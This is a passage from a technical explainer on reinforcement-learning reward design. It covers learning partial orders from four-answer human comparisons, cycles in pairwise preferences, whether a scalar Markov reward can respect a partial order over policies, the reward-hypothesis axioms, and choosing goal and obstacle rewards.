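| (2, 2): e^score | 7.39 | 0.14 | 1.65 | 1 |
| (2, 2): probability | 0.726 | 0.013 | 0.162 | 0.098 |
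| (2, −2): score | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.83 |
| (2, −2): e^score | 1 | 1 | 1.65 | 16.92 |
| (2, −2): probability | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.080 | 0.823 |

In the conflict, "better" and "worse" are equally likely. A person forced to pick one would in effect choose at random, as she would for two identical trajectories, so we cannot use forced answers to distinguish a sharp conflict from a perfect tie.

Under these formulas, the probability of "better" divided by that of "worse" is e^(δ₁ + … + δ_d), which is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with the sum of the objectives as its utility. So if people answer as the formulas assume and an analyst discards the other two answers, the standard method will learn a complete order that gives every objective the same weight. Nobody chose these weights, which follow from the units in which the model measures each utility.

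Setting κ = 1 works for the two pairs above but not for all others. If the differences are (2, 0), the first trajectory dominates because it is better on one objective and equal on the other, but the model gives "incomparable" a probability of 0.46 and "better" only 0.31. This happens because the standard deviation measures how unequal the differences are, not whether they have opposite signs. With κ = 0.5, "better" has a probability of 0.40 and "incomparable" 0.30.

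Drago and colleagues show that with two objectives, κ must be below 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for "better" to be more likely than "incomparable" whenever the first trajectory dominates. With three objectives, κ must be between about 0.31 and 0.61 to satisfy both this condition and the conditions at the extremes. With four or more objectives, no value of κ satisfies both.

### Why fitting the model is harder

Fitting means minimizing a loss, which for each recorded answer is −log of the probability the model assigned to that answer. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the utility difference, so when utilities are linear in their parameters, a search that keeps moving downhill reaches the best fit. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets the conditions at the extremes has a convex loss for all four answers.

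The proof assumes such a model exists and follows it along the line of pure conflict, δ = (x, −x), as x goes from −∞ to +∞.

1. "Incomparable" is the most likely of four answers at both ends, so its probability there is above 1/4 and its loss approaches a finite value. A convex function that approaches finite values in both directions must be flat, so "incomparable" has the same probability p all along the line.
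2. At x = 0, "equal" must be more likely than "incomparable", so p is below 1/2.
3. If "equal" kept some probability at one end, convexity would mean that its probability never falls on the way there. But it has to be above p at x = 0 and below p at the end. Its probability must therefore vanish at both ends.
4. "Better" and "worse" then share 1 − p at each end. Each must stay below p, so each has more than 1 − 2p, which is positive. By the reasoning of step 1, both are constant along the line.
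5. With the other three constant, "equal" is constant too, and since it vanishes at the ends it is zero everywhere. That contradicts step 2.

A search can therefore stop at a fit that is better than its neighbors but not the best.

To bound the error, Drago and colleagues assume that each utility is a weighted sum of k known features of the trajectory, such as the number of visits to each cell. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and learned answer probabilities, which is zero when the two agree. The bound for the best fit to N comparisons shrinks as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. It grows in proportion to k and to d^1.5. If real people don't follow the model, the bound has an extra term for the error of the closest version of the model, which more data will not remove.

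For a fit that is only locally best, the bound has another term that does not shrink with more data. This term is proportional to how often people answer "incomparable", so the guarantee is weakest for the tasks that most need this answer. For two objectives, Drago and colleagues avoid this term with a procedure that finds the best fit by solving a finite number of convex problems. The number of problems grows only polynomially with the data when the number of features is fixed. They leave an efficient procedure for three or more objectives as an open problem.

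### What the answers reveal about the objectives

A model can predict the answers well without identifying the objectives. The four probabilities depend on δ only through its sum and its spread, so any change to the utilities that preserves both leaves the probabilities unchanged.

With two objectives, varied enough comparisons leave only two ambiguities (apart from a constant added to each utility, which doesn't affect any comparison). First, the answers don't show which objective is speed and which is safety, but this is harmless. Second, they don't fix the scale, because a wider conflict with a lower κ produces the same answers as a narrower conflict with a higher κ. For example, differences of (5, −1) with κ = 1/3 give the same four probabilities as (3, 1) with κ = 1, even though (5, −1) is a conflict and (3, 1) is a case of dominance. The analyst can't tell from the answers alone which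 is right, so they have to fix κ in advance.

Drago and colleagues recommend a value at least as high as the person's true κ. A higher value shrinks the learned conflicts, so the learned order may rank pairs that the person would leave unranked. But with two objectives, following this recommendation ensures that any policy that maximizes a weighted sum of the learned utilities also maximizes some weighted sum of the true ones. If both weights are positive, the policy is undominated under the true utilities. Overestimating κ also makes the search miss some policies that put very unequal weights on the objectives.

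With three objectives, the ambiguity is much worse. Differences of (3.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 2.5, 2.5) have the same sum and the same spread, so the model gives them the same four probabilities. Yet the first trajectory is better on all three objectives in one case and worse on the first objective in the other. Both sets of differences belong to a continuous family of rotations, which no number of comparisons will narrow down.

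None of this changes the sum of the utilities, so the policies that maximize it can always be recovered. Policies that maximize a weighted sum with nearly equal weights also stay undominated. With three objectives and more unequal weights, this guarantee is only approximate. Another policy could be better on all three objectives at once, but not by more than a quarter of the widest range that any objective covers. With four or more objectives, the guarantee holds only for nearly equal weights. Drago and colleagues conjecture that four answers don't contain enough information to identify many objectives, whatever the model.

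A designer with many objectives therefore needs more information than an overall comparison provides. Some researchers get it directly by asking the person to compare answers on each objective separately, for example which answer is more helpful and then which is less harmful. This is more work for the person.

### The grid-world illustration

Drago and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity on a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and moves for 20 steps without slipping. One objective rewards time in the bottom-right corner, and another rewards being near the top row. A third, which they use only in the three-objective version, penalizes cells next to two obstacles. In each of ten runs, a simulated person answered 5,000 comparisons.

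With two objectives, the fit recovered the corner reward almost exactly, and the top-row reward kept its row-by-row pattern. With three objectives, part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the other two reward maps, and the top-row map showed a positive reward in the target corner. Rotations would produce this kind of mixing.

The illustration doesn't test the method on real people. It simulates a person's answers using the same multi-objective Bradley–Terry model that the method assumes, and it gives the learner the correct number of objectives and the correct κ. The illustration also doesn't check the error bounds, because the optimizer isn't guaranteed to find even a locally best fit. The results are reward maps, and the illustration doesn't train policies on them or compare the method with ordinary preference learning. Drago and colleagues leave other environments and people whose answers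 don't follow the model to future work.

### From trajectories to policies

People compare trajectories, but the designer wants an order over policies. Drago and colleagues therefore average the utility vectors of the trajectories a policy can produce, weighted by their probabilities, to get the policy's expected utility vector. Dominance then works as before, with expected utilities as the statistics.

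Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, prove that a set of utilities can represent preferences over lotteries that may leave pairs unranked but satisfy the other standard axioms. The person prefers one lottery to another only when its expected utility is at least as high under every utility in the set. A policy is a lottery over trajectories, so the result applies to policies.

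Suppose a person has two utilities for the five policies. One gives 0.95ᵗ for reaching the goal at step t, and the other gives −1 for hitting an obstacle.

| Policy | Expected goal utility | Expected obstacle utility |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.81 | −0.10 |
| Middle | 0.76 | −0.07 |
| Long | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| Careless | 0.69 | −0.15 |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |

The goal–obstacle rule could not rank these two paths, but the long path now dominates the careless one because of this person's attitude to delay. If she were less patient, with 0.9 instead of 0.95, the long path's goal utility would fall to 0.52, below the careless path's 0.56, and the two would be incomparable again. Learning an order can therefore rank pairs that a general rule must leave unranked, provided the learned utilities are right.

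Comparisons of single runs are a poor way to learn those utilities in a goal–obstacle task. The ranking of outcomes behind the goal–obstacle rule compares any two runs, so someone who accepts it has no reason to call two runs incomparable. The conflict appears only in the probabilities. A learner could infer the sizes of the utilities from how often she wavers, but the inference would depend entirely on the assumed model of her wavering.

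It seems better to ask about policies directly, or about batches of runs. Karni and Vierø propose measuring how much a person leaves unranked by the range of sure payments that she cannot rank against a gamble. A designer could adapt this by keeping the long path fixed and varying the short path's obstacle risk. If the person clearly prefers the short path when the risk is below 4% and the long path when it is above 12%, she leaves an eight-point range unranked. Forcing her to choose at every risk level would hide that range, because the designer would see only a single switching point.

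### Cycles

Another way to rank two policies, without using utilities, is to compare runs of each and prefer the policy whose run is better more often. Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe this criterion as popular but crucially flawed because it can produce cycles.

Suppose three policies always reach the goal, each at one of three equally likely steps:

- A arrives at step 1, 6 or 8.
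- B arrives at step 2, 4 or 9.
- C arrives at step 3, 5 or 7.

A arrives before B in five of the nine combinations, B before C in five, and C before A in five. Each policy therefore loses to another, even though there is only one objective and everyone agrees that sooner is better. The winning frequency doesn't measure how much sooner the winner arrives, so A gets no extra credit for arriving at step 1. A policy's expected utility is the same whichever policy it is compared with, so ranking by expected utility can't produce a cycle. The goal–obstacle rule also avoids a cycle, by leaving all three policies unranked.

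A designer who still wants to use winning frequencies can let the agent randomize. Buffet and colleagues describe a solution that treats the choice of policy as a two-player game in which each player tries to win the comparison. Such a game always has an equilibrium in mixed policies. Here the equilibrium is to pick A, B or C with equal probability, and no rival beats that mixture more than half the time.

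*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to tasks with long or endless runs. Its *Markov decision contest* replaces the reward with a preference margin, a number for each pair of state–action combinations that is positive when the first is preferred. A policy is optimal if its average margin against every other policy is zero or more, with each combination weighted by how often it occurs in the long run. The preferences may contain cycles, as can happen when a robot's designer prefers whichever option is better on two of three features, or when a majority vote combines several people's preferences.

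Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that some optimal policy needs only the current state, though it may have to randomize, and they show how to find one efficiently. With 11 states and four actions, a linear program with 56 variables is enough, although there are about four million policies that pick one fixed action per state. The proofs assume that each such policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states. This assumption fails when the goal and the lava are both absorbing. Colaço Carr studies a discounted version in a master's thesis.

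Colaço Carr and colleagues tested their learning algorithm on 13 simulated control tasks with runs of up to 2,048 steps. On 12 of the tasks, the confidence interval for its learning efficiency was above an earlier method's or overlapped with it. They conclude that their algorithm learns significantly more efficiently, but overlapping intervals are weak support for that. Only two tasks had cyclic preferences, and in the other 11 the margin was just a difference in reward.

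A contest has no separate value for "incomparable". A margin of zero means indifference, but the model does not require indifference to be transitive. A designer could set the margin to zero between short and long and between long and careless, but still give short a positive margin over careless. In a one-step choice with such margins, the options that lose to no other option are exactly the undominated ones. Differences in reward could not reproduce these margins, because the two zeros would mean that all three options have equal rewards, which would make the third margin zero as well.

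## Testing whether one scalar reward can carry the order

Most training methods need a number to maximize, so a designer with a partial order will usually try to turn it into a scalar reward. She might want that reward to do any of three things:

- *pick* an undominated policy, so that no available policy dominates the one with the highest expected return
- *respect* the order, so that A has a higher expected return than B whenever A dominates B, and policies she judges equal have equal returns
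- *reproduce* the order, so that A has a higher expected return than B exactly when A dominates B, and unranked pairs stay unranked

If a reward respects the order, the policy with the highest return is undominated, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher return. The converse is false. Among the five policies of the earlier example, the goal–obstacle rule ranks only short over careless and middle over careless. Suppose the reward is 1 for every step in the background and 0 in the end states. Waiting, which is undominated, then has the highest return. But the careless path lasts 3.7 steps on average and the short path lasts 2, so this reward ranks careless above short.

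A reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for hitting an obstacle does better. With γ = 0.9, the expected returns are 0.65 for short, 0.56 for middle, 0.50 for long, 0.44 for careless and 0 for waiting. These returns satisfy both of the rule's comparisons, but they also rank the eight pairs that the rule leaves open, as any scalar reward would. So no scalar reward can reproduce an order that contains an incomparable pair, and giving two policies equal returns doesn't make them incomparable.

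A designer who already knows an undominated policy can easily write a reward that picks it, by giving the agent 1 whenever it takes that policy's action and 0 otherwise. This doesn't help a designer who hoped that training would find the policy for her. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) adds that training sometimes cannot find the best policy, and that a reward ranking the other policies correctly is more likely to provide a useful signal along the way. For both reasons, respecting the order is the most useful of the three to test for.

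### Filling the gaps

A reward that respects a partial order fills its gaps without contradicting any stated comparison. This is always possible when only a ranking is needed. Szpilrajn (1930), in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel*, proved that every partial order extends to a complete ranking, and *To Infinity and Beyond* (2019) gives the theorem for strict partial orders on sets of any size. On a finite set, we can build the ranking from the top down by repeatedly choosing an item that the partial order places below no other remaining item. The five policies have 120 possible rankings without ties, and 40 of them place careless below both short and middle.

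The designer may also have judged some policies equal. *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem* (Zeller and Stevens, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof of a more general version of the theorem that allows such ties.

A quicker way to fill the gaps is to sort the items into layers. Layer 0 contains all undominated items, layer 1 contains the items that become undominated once layer 0 is removed, and so on. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (2025) uses the layer number as a substitute that takes less computation than a set of several utilities, and shows that it is enough to construct the undominated strategies needed in the paper. However, the order can't be recovered from the layer numbers. Among the five policies, careless is alone in layer 1, so it has a worse number than long, although the two are incomparable.

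Not every complete ranking of policies comes from a Markov reward. In the Russell–Norvig grid, a reward consists of 36 numbers, one for each direction in each of the nine cells, and those numbers fix the expected returns of all 262,144 policies. The designer therefore can't move one policy up the ranking without moving others, and there may be no Markov reward that produces a complete ranking extending her partial order.

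### Tasks that no Markov reward respects

Abel and colleagues investigated whether one scalar reward can capture each of three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial order over policies, and a partial order over trajectories. They consider only policies that pick one fixed action per state. For an order over policies, every stated comparison must hold between the expected returns from the start state. For an order over trajectories, it must hold between the discounted returns of single runs. For a set of acceptable policies, the strict reading requires all of them to tie for the highest return, while the looser one lets their returns differ as long as each beats every unacceptable policy. A reward that meets these conditions respects the task, but it may place pairs that Alice, the designer in their story, has not ranked in either order or make them tie.

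"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that for each kind of task there is some environment in which no Markov reward works. Its simplest example has two states and two actions. The only acceptable policy takes action 2 in the left state, where the agent starts, and action 1 in the right state. But action 2 keeps the agent in the left state, so the agent never reaches the right one. A policy that takes action 2 in both states therefore produces the same runs and earns the same return, so no reward can rank it below the acceptable policy.

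This limitation is mild. If Alice cares what the agent would do in the right state, perhaps because someone might push it there, she can have some runs start there. Abel and colleagues point out that their framework allows an average over several starting states, because one can add a new start state that leads to each with the desired probability. The limitation doesn't affect the goal–obstacle rule, because that rule treats two policies with identical curves as equal.

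Their second example is more serious. Suppose a robot drives through two corridors, one after the other, and keeps left or right in each. The task is to keep left in exactly one of them. Write LR for "left in the first corridor, right in the second", and r₁ and r₂ for the rewards in the two corridors. Then:

return(LR) = r₁(L) + γr₂(R)

return(RL) = r₁(R) + γr₂(L)

return(LL) = r₁(L) + γr₂(L)

return(RR) = r₁(R) + γr₂(R)

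Adding the first two gives the same total as adding the last two:

return(LR) + return(RL) = return(LL) + return(RR)

If LR and RL both have the highest possible return m, the left side is 2m. Neither LL nor RR can exceed m, so both equal m, and the unwanted policies tie with the wanted ones. The looser reading also fails, because if LR and RL each beat both LL and RR, the left side would be larger than the right. The same equation rules out the more natural task of staying on the *same* side in both corridors. Abel and colleagues note that no change to γ or to the transition probabilities makes the task expressible.

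The proof of their algorithm contains a condition that explains many such failures. From any policy, one can reach an optimal policy by changing the action in one state at a time without lowering the return. If every acceptable policy has a higher return than every unacceptable one, a path that starts at an acceptable policy passes only through acceptable policies. So any two acceptable policies must be connected by a chain of acceptable policies, each differing from the next in a single state. LR and RL fail this condition because they differ in two states and both policies between them are unacceptable.

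Abel and colleagues also give the example of "always move in the same direction" on a grid. The four acceptable policies, one per direction, all differ in every cell, so no chain connects them. DeepMind's (2021) summary of the work for general readers uses the task of going all the way around a grid either clockwise or counterclockwise, which fails for the same reason.

None of these failures involves incomparability, because a task that divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones compares every pair, treating policies in the same group as tied. So a scalar Markov reward can fail to represent an order in two ways. It always ranks or ties policies that the order leaves incomparable, and it sometimes can't represent an order even when all the policies are comparable.

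### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward if there is one. It relies on the fact that expected return is linear in the rewards. For a policy A, let ρ_A(s, a) be the discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s:

ρ_A(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t)

The expected return of A is then the sum of R(s, a) · ρ_A(s, a) over all states and actions. Once the ρ values are known, each comparison between policies becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards R. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

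1. Compute ρ for every policy that appears in a stated comparison.
2. For each statement that A is better than B, require that A's return exceed B's by at least ε. For each statement that they are equal, require equal returns.
3. Use linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints, to find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. (The rewards need bounds, such as −1 and 1, because otherwise multiplying them all by ten would also multiply ε by ten.)
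4. If the largest ε is positive, return the rewards. If not, report that no Markov reward respects the order.

In the corridor task, requiring LR to beat LL means γ(r₂(R) − r₂(L)) ≥ ε, and requiring RL to beat RR means γ(r₂(L) − r₂(R)) ≥ ε. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so ε cannot be positive.

Leaving aside stated ties, every failure has this form. By a standard result on linear inequalities, no reward respects the order if and only if some mixture of the better policies has the same ρ as the matching mixture of the worse ones. For example, an agent that flips a coin between LR and RL keeps left in each corridor half the time, and so does one that flips a coin between LL and RR. The expected return under a Markov reward depends only on how often the agent takes each action in each state, so the reward can't rank one mixture above the other.

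The goal–obstacle order cannot fail this way. If each policy in one mixture dominates its counterpart in another, the first mixture also has the better curves, so the two mixtures can't have the same ρ. Tiered Reward is one reward that respects this order.

The algorithm takes as input the transition probabilities, the discount factor, the start state and the list of comparisons. Its running time is polynomial in the length of the list. With N constraints, computing the visit counts takes time roughly proportional to N, and Abel and colleagues say that solving the linear program takes time on the order of N³. A ranking of all the policies in the Russell–Norvig grid has about 262,000 constraints, and the cube of that is about 18 quadrillion. So the algorithm is practical for a short list of comparisons, but not for a rule that orders the entire policy space.

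For a set of acceptable policies there is a shortcut. It is enough to compare the acceptable policies with their neighbors, the unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single state. Any other unacceptable policy can climb to an optimal one by single changes, and it has to pass through a neighbor on the way. If all the neighbors are worse than the acceptable policies, so is everything that climbs through them. In the grid, a policy has at most 27 neighbors, since each of nine cells allows three other directions. (The paper bounds the number of neighbors by the number of actions times the number of acceptable policies, which would allow only four per policy. The bound should also include the number of states, but the algorithm remains polynomial.)

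The speed depends on letting rewards take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that the problem becomes NP-hard if the rewards may take only finitely many values, such as 0 and 1, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a reward-design problem. The puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that a list of conditions holds, each involving three variables. Each variable gets two end states, one for "true" and one for "false", and the designer's comparisons ensure that exactly one of them has reward 1. A condition such as "at least one of these three is true" becomes an action that leads to the three "true" states with equal probability, and the designer requires this action to be better than one worth 0. A reward that meets all the comparisons therefore gives a solution to the puzzle.

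### One reward for several environments

A designer who wants a single reward for several buildings can put the constraints from all of them into one linear program if the buildings share the same states and actions. But Abel and colleagues show that there may be no reward that satisfies all the constraints together, even if there is one for each building separately.

In their example, the agent starts in room 1 or room 2 with equal probability, and the task is to take action 1 in room 1 and action 2 in room 2. In the first building, action 1 means "stay" and action 2 means "switch rooms", so a successful agent ends up in room 1 and stays there. In the second building, the effects are swapped, so a successful agent ends up in room 2. If the reward depends only on the room, the first building requires a higher reward for room 1, and the second requires a higher reward for room 2.

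This particular conflict disappears if the reward may depend on the action, because the designer can then reward the right action in each room. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar conflicts exist for such rewards too, and a stated tie is enough to produce one. Suppose the agent acts once, and the designer judges that acting correctly only in room 1 is exactly as good as acting correctly only in room 2, while acting correctly in both is better than either. In a building where the agent is equally likely to start in either room, the extra reward for a correct action must be the same in both rooms. In a building where it starts in room 1 one time in five, the extra reward must be four times as large in room 1 as in room 2, so no single reward fits both buildings.

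The designer can write a rule like the goal–obstacle rule without knowing the building, but a reward from the linear program is guaranteed to work only in the buildings whose transition probabilities she supplied.

### Experiments on random tasks

To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, with 200 sets for each data point. Each environment had four states, three actions, random transition probabilities and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two policies, except when they were varying one of these features.

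In nearly all cases, some of the random tasks had no suitable reward. More tasks were expressible under the looser reading, which lets acceptable policies differ in return, than under the strict one. The share of expressible tasks fell as the sets grew and as the policies within a set became more different. This last trend is the clearest, and the chain condition explains it, since policies that differ in many states need many acceptable policies between them.

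Abel and colleagues conclude that inexpressible tasks are more than contrived corner cases. This holds for random tasks, but designers rarely want a random collection of policies. A set such as "anything that avoids the lava" has much more structure, and the experiments don't measure how often such tasks are inexpressible. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends may depend on their choice of environments.

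In a second experiment, they used the algorithm to design a reward for the Russell–Norvig grid, with a 35% chance of slipping. Two policies were acceptable, both extremely cautious near the fire. They then trained an agent with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state, for 250 episodes of ten steps, and repeated this 50 times. With the designed reward, the agent quickly learned one of the acceptable policies. With the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned more slowly and settled on a policy slightly different from both. They note that this is to be expected, given how much knowledge the designed reward contains. Alice had to name the two best policies before the algorithm could build the reward, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the method helps someone who doesn't know the answer in advance.

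### The axioms behind a reward

The *reward hypothesis*, proposed by the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a scalar reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out exactly which conditions a person's preferences must meet for the hypothesis to be true. They start from preferences over probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. A person prefers one policy to another if, from some time onwards, she always prefers the distribution of histories that the first policy produces.

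Write A ≿ B for "A is at least as good as B". They prove that a Markov reward can represent the preferences if and only if five axioms hold:

1. *Completeness*: for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both.
2. *Transitivity*: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
3. *Independence*: A ≿ B exactly when a lottery between A and C is at least as good as the same lottery with B in place of A.
4. *Continuity*: if A ≿ B ≿ C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
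5. *Temporal γ-indifference*: adding the same step t to the front of both A and B multiplies the difference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1.

The first four are the classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they guarantee that some utility function on whole histories represents the preferences. One can always turn that utility into a reward by paying the agent the change in utility at each step, but this reward may depend on the entire history. The fifth axiom lets the reward depend on the latest step alone. If h is a history and t is a step that comes before it, the utility then satisfies

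u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

The discount may vary from step to step, so this is more flexible than the fixed γ of the standard model.

Incomparability breaks completeness. Indifference doesn't, as Bowling and colleagues point out, because it is a judgment about the pair.

In the goal–obstacle order, continuity fails as well. A sure goal at step 2 is better than waiting, and waiting is better than a sure obstacle at step 2. But every lottery between the goal and the obstacle is incomparable with waiting, so no lottery is exactly as good. Continuity requires the designer to name a break-even point, and doing so fixes the exchange rate. If she says that a 90% chance of the goal and a 10% chance of the obstacle is exactly as good as waiting, she has made avoiding an obstacle nine times as important as reaching the goal. (Someone can also give up continuity while keeping completeness,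 which leads to rewards made of several numbers in order of priority, as Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show.)

The failures that Abel and colleagues found have other causes. In the example with the unreachable state, Alice prefers one of two policies that produce identical histories, which conflicts with the way Bowling and colleagues derive preferences over policies from preferences over histories. The corridor task violates temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, adding the same step to the front of two histories can shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it. In the corridor task, keeping right in the second corridor is better if the robot kept left in the first, but worse if it kept right. Bowling and colleagues report that follow-up work by Abel and others solves this problem by enlarging the state. If the state records which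 side the robot took first, the reward can depend on both choices. Enlarging the state doesn't help with incomparability, because the reward still gives every policy a number.

*The Reward Hypothesis is False* proves that no scalar Markov reward can express certain natural tasks in three areas: multi-objective tasks, risk-averse tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. For Bowling and colleagues, by contrast, whether a scalar reward is enough depends on whether one accepts the axioms as requirements on goals.

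### Whether goals should be complete

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and that anyone who writes one should ask whether that is appropriate. On the completeness axiom, it cites Ruth Chang, who holds that one thing can only be greater than another in some respect. A stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but not simply greater. The paper concludes that a reward can only encode goals that leave no options incomparable. This is right if encoding a goal means reproducing it. But a designer can still use a reward that respects her incomplete order, provided she doesn't mistake the rankings it adds for her own judgments.

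*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) argues from biology that completeness fails. Hamidi and Deacon say that a living thing's ultimate goal is to survive long enough to replicate, and that evolution promotes this by opening up new niches. Grass and grasshoppers live in different niches, and there is no fact about which is better. Hamidi and Deacon infer that the goal of persisting allows no complete ordering, so no scalar reward can represent it.

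The example doesn't quite support this. Nobody can rank grass against grasshoppers, but that doesn't show that a grasshopper, or a designer, has incomplete preferences over the options it actually faces. Hamidi and Deacon also describe survival as a threshold that an organism either meets or misses. A threshold alone gives a complete order with two levels. It gives a partial order only if we also assume that the options above it are incomparable rather than equally good, which is the point in dispute. The choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist is better evidence, because one person faces both options and a small improvement to one doesn't settle the choice.

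Their second, stronger argument concerns independence. Many biological goals have the form "gather food while keeping risk within a limit". Suppose a designer ranks every policy with an obstacle risk of at most 5% above every policy with a higher risk, and within each group prefers the higher chance of reaching the goal. Policy A reaches the goal with probability 0.90 at a risk of 0.04, and policy B reaches it with probability 0.94 at a risk of 0.06, so A is better. Now let a coin flip decide whether the robot follows the policy or waits. The risks fall to 0.02 and 0.03, both within the limit, and B is now better because its chance of reaching the goal is 0.47 against 0.45. Mixing two policies with the same alternative in this way can't reverse the order of their expected returns. The designer's order has no incomparable pairs, so the risk limit alone prevents a scalar reward from representing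 it.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, borrow a distinction from linguistics, treating reward as the syntax of a goal and preferences over policies as its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same ordering of policies. On this view, a designer who turns a partial order into a reward changes its meaning, because the reward's meaning is a complete ranking. Abel and Ho list completeness among the disputed assumptions, citing Chang and Aumann, and leave open which axioms goals should satisfy.

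(They also restate the main theorem of Abel and colleagues too strongly, as if *every* finite environment had a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. The original theorem says only that some environments do. In an environment with a single state, paying 1 for each acceptable action expresses any such set.)

A designer can choose one policy for the robot to run without ranking all the others, just as a patient can take one of two treatments without judging it better. The need to choose is therefore not enough to justify a scalar reward. Defenders of scalar rewards have a stronger argument about training, because an algorithm that maximizes expected return has to compare whatever policies it comes across, including incomparable ones, and a number lets it do so.

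A designer who accepts this can still check how much the extra rankings matter. Of the five policies, short ranks highest when the obstacle penalty is 1, and long ranks highest when it is 5. Both rewards respect the order, so the penalty alone determines the choice between short and long.

### Other formalisms

Changing the formalism doesn't necessarily preserve the gaps. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying an objective, including multi-objective methods, logical formulas about how a run unfolds, and "reward machines", which keep a small memory of past events. They count one formalism as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ordering of policies that the other can. They find that none is both highly expressive and easy to optimize with current techniques. Several, such as reward machines and maximizing long-run average reward,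 can each express tasks that the others can't.

But their definition of an objective only admits complete orders, with ties allowed, so even the most expressive formalisms in the comparison can't reproduce an order with an incomparable pair. A designer can still use the comparison to see which formalism might respect an order that a Markov reward can't, such as the one in the corridor task.

### When a best policy exists without a reward

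Even if no reward can reproduce someone's preferences, there may still be a best policy. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) calls a policy optimal if it is at least as good as every other policy from every history that can occur. In the paper's setting, runs have a fixed length and a policy may use the whole history.

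A complete and transitive ranking is not enough to guarantee an optimal policy. In one counterexample, the agent acts twice and makes a random observation in between. Under the ranking, a particular action is good if the run is sure to begin in one specific way, and bad otherwise. At the start, that beginning is not yet sure, so the best plan is never to take the action. If the run then does begin that way, the best continuation is to take it, so no policy is best at both moments. Extending a partial order to a complete ranking by hand, as Szpilrajn's theorem allows, could produce a ranking with the same defect.

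The missing condition is *consistency*, which requires that if B is at least as good as A, then mixing each with the same chance of some C leaves B's mixture at least as good as A's. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a complete, transitive and consistent ranking always has a deterministic optimal policy. Consistency is weaker than independence because it allows mixing to turn a strict preference into a tie.

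One example is a designer who regards some event as an unacceptable risk. She places every policy that might cause the event below every policy that can't, and ranks the risky ones only by how likely the event is. Two safe policies of different quality therefore rank equally once each is mixed with the same chance of the event. No reward can reproduce this ranking, but the ranking still has an optimal policy.

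The theorem still assumes that the ranking is complete. If some policies can't be compared, a policy is optimal only if it is at least as good as every other policy. None of the five policies meets this condition, although four of them are undominated.

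## Building a reward for goals and obstacles

The linear program of Abel and colleagues needs a transition model and a list of comparisons. For the goal–obstacle order, a designer needs neither and only has to choose three numbers, the rewards for obstacle, background and goal states. However, making the obstacle reward the lowest and the goal reward the highest is not enough.

The obvious choice is to give lava a lower reward than background, and background a lower reward than the goal. Zhou and colleagues tested 1,000 random rewards with this ordering on the slippery Russell–Norvig grid with γ = 0.9, and 90.5% of them led to dominated policies. They also give three examples, called R, G and B.

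| Reward | Lava | Background | Goal | Best policy under this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | −1 | −0.1 | +1 | undominated |
| G | −1 | 0 | +0.5 | undominated |
| B | −1 | −0.9 | 0 | dominated |

The policies that come from R and G both dominate the policy that comes from B. According to Zhou and colleagues, this is roughly because B doesn't encourage the agent to reach the goal and does little to keep it out of the lava. Calculating the value of each kind of run shows the exact reason.

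### What a run is worth

Suppose an end state pays its reward once, when the agent enters it, and nothing afterwards. An agent that wanders in the background forever collects the background reward at every step, which adds up to

c = r_background / (1 − γ)

An agent that reaches a goal at step t collects the background reward at steps 0 to t − 1 and then the goal reward:

r_background · (1 + γ + … + γᵗ⁻¹) + γᵗ · r_goal = c(1 − γᵗ) + γᵗ · r_goal = c + γᵗ(r_goal − c)

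Write a for the gap r_goal − c, and b for the gap c − r_obstacle. A run that reaches a goal at step t is then worth c + aγᵗ, a run that hits an obstacle at step t is worth c − bγᵗ, and a run that never ends is worth c. Averaging over all the runs of a policy gives its expected return:

value = c + a · E[γ^(goal time)] − b · E[γ^(obstacle time)]

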